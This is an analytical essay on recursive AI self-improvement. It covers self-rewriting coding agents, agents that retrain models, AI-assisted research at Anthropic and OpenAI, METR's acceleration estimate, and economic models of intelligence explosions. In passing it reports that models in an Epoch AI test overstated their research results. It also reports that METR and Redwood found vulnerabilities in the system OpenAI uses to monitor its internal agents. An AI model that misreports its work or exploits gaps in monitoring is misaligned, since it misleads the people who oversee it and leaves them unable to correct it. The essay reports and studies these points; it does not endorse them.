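The same experiment measured how gains change over repeated attempts. Each agent had four rounds to get its repair to pass the project's tests on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, where 1 would mean going from no tests passed to all of them. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033. These figures fit the theory but don't really test it, because tasks an agent had already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds and the remaining tasks were harder. The agents were also revising their repairs rather than their own code.

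In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming on real software projects, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that each commit (a saved set of changes) was roughly 77% as large as the one before. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, with a figure of 86%. Shrinking changes don't by themselves show that anyone has reached a ceiling, because most work starts with big changes and ends with polishing. To distinguish a ceiling from ordinary polishing, the researchers propose holding the model fixed and adding tools one at a time to see whether new tasks become solvable, but they have not run that experiment.

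### Having agents retrain the model

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can raise the limit set by a frozen model. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE² did not include retraining. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents rewriting their own training scripts but postponed that work because training takes so much computing.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of it. They gave AI agents three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and asked them to improve each model at maths, code, science, medicine and finance at the same time. In each of five rounds, the agent searched the public site Hugging Face for training data, chose what to keep, adjusted the training settings and trained the model. It then read the test results and revised its written principles for the next round. The researchers measured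 progress on separate tests that the agents never saw.

Claude Code running Opus 5 did best, with an average gain of 2.3 percentage points in the round that scored highest on the tests the agent could see. OpenAI's Codex gained 0.6 points, and an open-source agent using a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. These averages include large trade-offs. Under Claude Code, one of the models gained 14.8 points in medicine and 12.6 in code but lost 4.3 in maths. The scaffold mattered a lot here too. The same language model produced gains from 0.2 to 4.3 points in different scaffolds.

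In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the visible scores peaked before the last round. The agents could improve a model by retraining it, but they usually couldn't keep improving it for five rounds. This may be partly because the experiment allowed only a small amount of data per round and a low-compute training method that adds a few adjustable weights to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. The loop also lacked its most important step, since Opus 5 was choosing data for models much weaker than itself, and none of the models it trained took over choosing data for the next round.

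## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic's engineers and researchers use each Claude model to help develop the next, and OpenAI works in much the same way. People still direct the work at both companies. Because the companies train new weights as well as write new scaffolds, they can improve their systems beyond the limits of any one frozen model.

### Who does what

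According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, building a leading model takes both engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing systems and oversee training. Researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. People at Anthropic did nearly all of this themselves until 2023, when they began pasting code snippets from chatbots into their files. By 2025, agents could write and edit entire files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents.

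Suppose a team wants a model to learn more from long documents. A person decides that the problem is worth solving and chooses how to measure success. Claude then writes a dozen versions of the training code, tries each on a small model, fixes the ones that crash and reports which did best. A person decides whether to trust the result and whether to use it in the next large training run. Anthropic says Claude can already match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse than they are at choosing goals.

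The loop therefore has two selectors, as EURISKO did: automatic tests, which quickly reject most bad variants, and people, who decide more slowly what goes into the next model. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, so it has another copy of Claude check every proposed change. Judging by a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

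A round of bootstrapping takes a few months. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best model went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's internal figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of this work Claude does and how well. Code is "merged" when the company accepts it into its shared codebase.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
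| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Average speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The first two rows measure quantity. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic wouldn't have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less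 to it than four years of work on something more important.

Staff estimates have the same problem. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, participants reported working a median of three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people are bad at estimating such gains.

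Taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain from AI would help Anthropic as much as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls a gain of this size very unlikely.

The speed-up test is a small version of the research loop. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. A 52-fold speed-up would cut an hour of training to about 70 seconds. This is a large improvement in under a year, but code that a person can make four times as fast in a working day is very inefficient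 to begin with. AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1% when it worked on Gemini's training code, which specialists had already tuned for years.

The last two rows come closer to measuring the judgement that Claude is supposed to lack. In one open-ended task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. But a second Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the first.

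For the next-step test, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. Because the sample included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score of 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. With only 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by eight or nine points either way.

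In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success on a scale from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97%. They used about $18,000 of computing and worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the two people. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

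### METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR, an outside group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, though METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

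Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

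The main remaining measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions about the spread of difficulty among tasks. When METR varied these, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

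When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the trend. The later internal models continue the steeper line.

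Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In August, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

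Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before then, which would make the later rise look steeper.

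The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, because even the lowest of METR's estimates is above 1. The claim that AI caused most of it depends much more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR's independence makes the claim somewhat more credible, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps.

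The first separates better methods from larger training runs. Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A method that gets the same result from half the computing doubles effective compute. If effective compute used to double four times a year, twice because of larger training runs and twice because of better methods, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply six doublings a year to reach a total of eight. That is three times as many as before. If better methods had supplied more than half of the original growth, they would have to speed up by less. Cotra estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

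The second step asks how much more labour this takes. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a model in which labour and experiment compute multiply:

R = c × L^a × X^b

Here R is the rate at which methods improve, L is research labour, X is experiment compute, and c is a constant. The powers a and b determine how much each input matters. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas model. Cotra sets both powers to one half. Doubling both inputs then doubles R, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.4, because the researchers have more ideas than they can test. Doubling R with labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

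The table repeats this calculation for the rest of METR's range. The assumptions are that larger training runs and better methods previously contributed equally, that AI caused the whole speed-up, and that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

| Overall pace, relative to before | Pace of better methods | Labour needed (Cotra's powers) | Labour needed (Greenblatt's powers) |
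|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times | 7.4 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times | 19 times |

In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find, as they did in the chip industry. Faster progress means researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for the increasing difficulty. Anthropic can't hire twice as fast indefinitely, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the gain needed after several months of faster progress may be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

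Cotra compares tenfold labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times as many people, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one.

Anthropic's staff reported in October that the best internal AI model made them about 12 times as fast, which she takes as support for her estimate. Brinsa says the figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence, so the agreement between the two numbers doesn't add much. With METR's range for the overall pace, her own model gives anything from 2.6 to 25.

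As another check, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. If coding and other research work multiply in the same way as labour and compute, each raised to the power of one half, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Output more than doubles in every model he tried, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and the code is no wordier. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic's own caveat about lines of code gives some reason to doubt his estimate.

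Experiments can avoid both self-reports and counts of code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, that is, gives a trained model further training. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others had reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. Four successive gains of that size would multiply to more than tenfold, so Cotra's number is not absurd. But the pilot used one task with a clear score, which is the kind of work that AI does best.

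### Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute

Cotra assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it almost certainly didn't, because a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more compute.

The argument uses the same model with Greenblatt's exponents. A company should add experiment compute until the last unit is worth only what it costs. In this model, the value of one more unit depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI triples the effective labour, that value rises, and the company has to triple its compute to bring the value back down to the price.

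The rate at which methods improve then also triples. Labour multiplies it by 3^0.55, or about 1.8, and compute by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied contributions add up, labour accounts for 55% of the rise and compute for 45%. If we split METR's 80% in those proportions, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, experiment compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

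This would also change Cotra's result. If experiment compute has tripled, researchers need only three times the labour to triple the rate at which methods improve, instead of the nine times needed in Cotra's second step.

METR's interviews fit the objection. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes another researcher from the METR report as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that is separate from the compute researchers use for experiments.

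Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it infers the extra compute from a company's incentives instead of counting the chips that Anthropic's researchers used. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic has to buy more or take them from training and customers. If each doubling makes further compute much more expensive, the company will add less of it and AI's share will be larger. According to Barlark's summary, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. The company may also have been slow to move its chips around.

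The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If the extra compute was useful only because AI made it easy to run more experiments, METR could reasonably have credited the compute's effects to AI. But the distinction matters for a bootstrapping loop, because Anthropic can give all its researchers a better model in a day but can't triple their chips each time the models improve.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how it allocates its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report this allocation, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee it. During METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

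### How well AI does research alone

AI systems look much less capable in tests without human guidance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

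The first two models also overstated their results in their reports. This is a serious fault in a self-improvement loop, because a company that trusted such reports would adopt methods that don't work and base its next experiments on them.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from human work that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work assessed both results and rejected them. The agents could build and run experiments but couldn't turn them into research that experts accepted, which is also where Anthropic locates the difficulty. The test covered only two questions and is older than the newest models.

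The agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's safety experiment had a score to aim at, as did AIDE² in its search for better research agents, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The lack of a score can't fully explain why some agents fell short, because Epoch AI's models had a measurable goal and still fell far short of it. Inventing a training method may be harder than speeding up or combining existing ones.

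METR reports that AI at Anthropic can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured comes mostly from people using AI.

Anthropic argues that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose problems well. People would spend nearly all their time setting directions, which Anthropic says is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. But as with Engelbart's tools, the work left to people limits the gain. If setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time, the researcher can direct at most 20 times as much work. Cotra's tenfold gain is possible only if people still do no more than 10% of the original labour, and the rejected research suggests that judging results well may take more than that.

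People also have to check what the agents do, and this gets harder as the agents work longer on their own. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. The findings apply to the system on and before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its real operations.

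### Whether the pace is still rising

A single doubling of the pace is a large change, but hyperexponential growth requires a pace that keeps rising. The two are hard to distinguish with one year of data. If the old pace was one unit of progress a year, a jump to two in October 2025 would produce two units over the following year, and so would a steady rise from 1.5 to 2.5. The totals would differ only in the year after that, when the constant pace would produce two more units and the rising pace would produce three. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wider than that difference.

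Other measures also show that progress has sped up, but not that it is still speeding up. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that time horizons used to double every seven months and more recently doubled about every four. In November 2026, METR used new, harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The drop from seven months to four was clear, but the drop from four to 3.6 is too small to distinguish from a steady rate.

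Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which ends in a singularity. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can raise the rate of progress without any feedback from AI to research, as integrated circuits did for computing.

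The speedup could keep growing, because better models would help researchers work faster and build still better models sooner. Cotra calls this a reasonable default expectation, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic says none of the trends it can measure has begun to flatten, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of chips or energy, or a limit on how much judgement its current methods can teach a model.

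Anthropic's staff reported a gain from AI of about fourfold in March and about twelvefold in October. The two polls covered different people and used different methods, and even accurate figures wouldn't prove that the pace of progress is still increasing. In Cotra's model, the gain from AI has to keep growing just to keep progress at twice its old rate.

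## What makes a loop sustain itself

All seven loops used existing tools to build better ones, but most slowed down or stalled. The table compares what each loop improved, what selected the changes, how long a round took and how the gains changed. The last column lists what people or nature had to supply from outside the loop.

| Loop | What improved | Selector | Round time | Gain per round | Supplied from outside |
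|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Organisms, and sometimes their evolvability | Survival and reproduction | Hours for bacteria, about 25 years for humans | Shrank in Lenski's flasks; disputed for the history of life | Energy and changing surroundings |
| Compilers | Speed of compiled code | Tests, comparison of build stages, developers | Minutes to self-compile, about a year between major releases | A few per cent a year, with no sign of acceleration | Optimisations that people invented |
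| Chip design | Transistor density, computing per dollar | Simulations, then tests of real chips | About two years | Steady for decades, then smaller | Factories and ever more researchers |
| EURISKO | Designs and its own heuristics | Simulated battles, then Lenat | Minutes per battle, a day per review | Large in the war game, small in mathematics | Hand-written concepts and Lenat's judgement |
| Searches for training methods | Update rules and low-level code | Scores on chosen tasks | Hours to days, plus months of preparation | Grew at first for optimisers that started from nothing; 1% for Gemini's training | Tasks, scoring rules and usually the search procedure |
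| Self-rewriting coding agents | Scaffolds, and in Hyperagents the improvement procedure | Benchmarks | Hours | Mostly shrank | A frozen model and the benchmarks |
| AI companies in 2026 | Models, code and research methods | Automatic tests, then people | A few months | Rose after late 2025; unclear whether it is still rising | Goals, judgement, chips and money |

Every loop depended on something it didn't produce, and the loops that kept up their pace longest had a growing supply of it. Chip density doubled every two years for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. AI companies have expanded much faster than the chip industry did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about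 3.3-fold a year. Gains tended to shrink where the outside supply stayed the same, as with Lenski's bacteria, which get the same amount of glucose every day, and AIDE²'s agents, which used language models that nobody retrained.

Short rounds didn't make up for this, because the fastest loops also changed the least. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in hours, but this leaves the model inside it unchanged. Training a new model takes months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

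There are exceptions, but none shows a mature loop accelerating while its outside supplies stay constant, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining acceleration. Metz and colleagues' learned optimisers sped up their own training with no person involved, but they started from nothing and worked on a fixed set of tasks. Genomes may have grown faster than exponentially until the first vertebrates. Computing per dollar accelerated for much of the twentieth century, but much of that acceleration came before engineers had computers to design with.

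### When software supplies the labour

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology, and much of the recent work on AI feedback starts from it. For software, his equation is

dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once the software is twice as efficient, a team of the same size improves it at only 71% of the earlier percentage rate.

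If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever ideas get even slightly harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and absorbing the other factors into a new constant k gives

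dA/dt = k A^λ A^(1−β) = k A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is now p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. The percentage growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Under the same equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ = 0.6, then r = 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 3.7 years, and the model reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. If λ = 0.4, then r = 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% more time, so the same improvement takes seven years. But the first two doublings take 11.6 and 12.4 months respectively, a difference too small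 for any existing measure of AI progress to detect.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an early version of this loop in 1985. As Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Solomonoff imagined AI doing the research behind faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, a singularity follows four years from the start, as in the simple argument about chip design. This corresponds to λ = 1 (no duplicated work) and β = 0 (no increase in difficulty).

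His value for λ is reasonable, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. His value for β is too low. The history of chip research suggests about 0.2, but even then each doubling would take only 57% as long as the last. The weaker assumption is that faster chips are ready as soon as the thinking is done.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for AI to do all the research. In Jones's model, if research labour grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. So if research labour in a field doubles every two years and the efficiency of its software doubles every year, r is 2.

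Erdil and colleagues' best-documented case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured how much less computing it needed in 2024 than in 2013 to play equally well, and compared this with the research effort that went into the program. They made similar estimates for image recognition, for programs that learn from rewards, and for two kinds of mathematical problem-solver.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the image-recognition figure of 1.4. Eth and Davidson raise it by up to a factor of two for improvements, such as scaffolding, that multiply the benefits of better training, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that don't show up in efficiency data. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, because the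 historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing. Each of these adjustments is large enough to move r across the threshold.

Tadepalli (2026) gives a newer estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He focuses on the computing needed to run a model rather than to train it, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r just above 1. He also lists two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

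| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning from rewards | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
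| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only two of the ranges lie entirely above it. The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly which research to count. For Stockfish, the relevant researchers might be the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the smaller group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r.

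A more basic problem, Erdil and colleagues report, is that often no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). If the historical record can't show that researchers caused the progress, it is little help in estimating how many AI researchers would be needed to speed it up.

### Efficiency and capability

Jones's model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

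His own model divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress can raise the share of tasks AI can do (capability) or the amount of work each computer does on those tasks (efficiency). Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

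Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses the estimate of 1.07. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work people still do. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a range from 0.6 to 8.2. So on his estimates, AI is learning to do new research tasks quickly enough, and the cost of running it is the more likely obstacle.

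When he drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

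Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. From past data, they estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, and that doubling efficiency has taken about twice the research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points at least double the effective research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

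One estimate of how close Anthropic is to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave researchers no advantage at the start of that period and a fourfold advantage by the end, the latter figure being an estimate by Anthropic's staff. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but even so, the advantage grew by only 9% per point, well below the threshold.

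However, the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. Anthropic's staff later put their gain at about twelvefold. By the same arithmetic, the rise from fourfold to twelvefold would cross the threshold if the models had gained fewer than about seven points in between. Those polls are much too imprecise to establish that, but they show that new data could easily reverse the answer. The threshold may also be too low, because research inputs may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

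### How far an acceleration might go

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that its stock of chips stays fixed. Three inputs matter most:

- Software progress at first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
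- The returns ratio starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (10^6 to 10^16) before it reaches a limit.

The simulation proceeds one doubling at a time. The current value of r determines how long the next doubling takes, and r then falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

In about 60% of runs, the loop compressed at least three years of AI progress into one year or less. In about 20%, it compressed at least ten years of progress into that time. Davidson and Houlden say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and the distance to the limit is largely guesswork. They conclude more broadly that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a completely new approach to AI.

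Much of this comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software progress at eight times the old pace would deliver four years of overall progress in a year, even if it never sped up again. The acceleration that follows can be brief. If r starts at 1.2 and software can improve a billionfold before reaching its limit, about 30 doublings remain, and r falls by 0.04 with each one. It reaches 1 after five doublings, when the software is 32 times as good as at the start, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

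A loop below the threshold can still be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing to a more familiar pace.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a spurt can end, through the same limit that kept a faster kernel from saving much of Gemini's training time. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as with low-level code, so the parts that are harder to check would increasingly limit the overall pace. In Burtsev's model (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026), a period of acceleration also ends when the remaining improvements within one research approach become too hard, but a scientific breakthrough can start another.

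### The shortage of experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computers. If a company can run only ten experiments a week, it gets ten results whether it has a hundred ideas or a thousand. A loop that multiplies only the labour would then stall, however high r was.

How much a compute bottleneck matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, and the condition for acceleration is still λ > β. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, and acceleration requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. If β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an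 explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

At σ = 1, labour and compute combine multiplicatively, as in Cotra's calculation for Anthropic. Extra labour still helps, but the exponent λ is multiplied by labour's share. If that share is one half, the effective λ in the earlier example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) falls to 0.3, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time.

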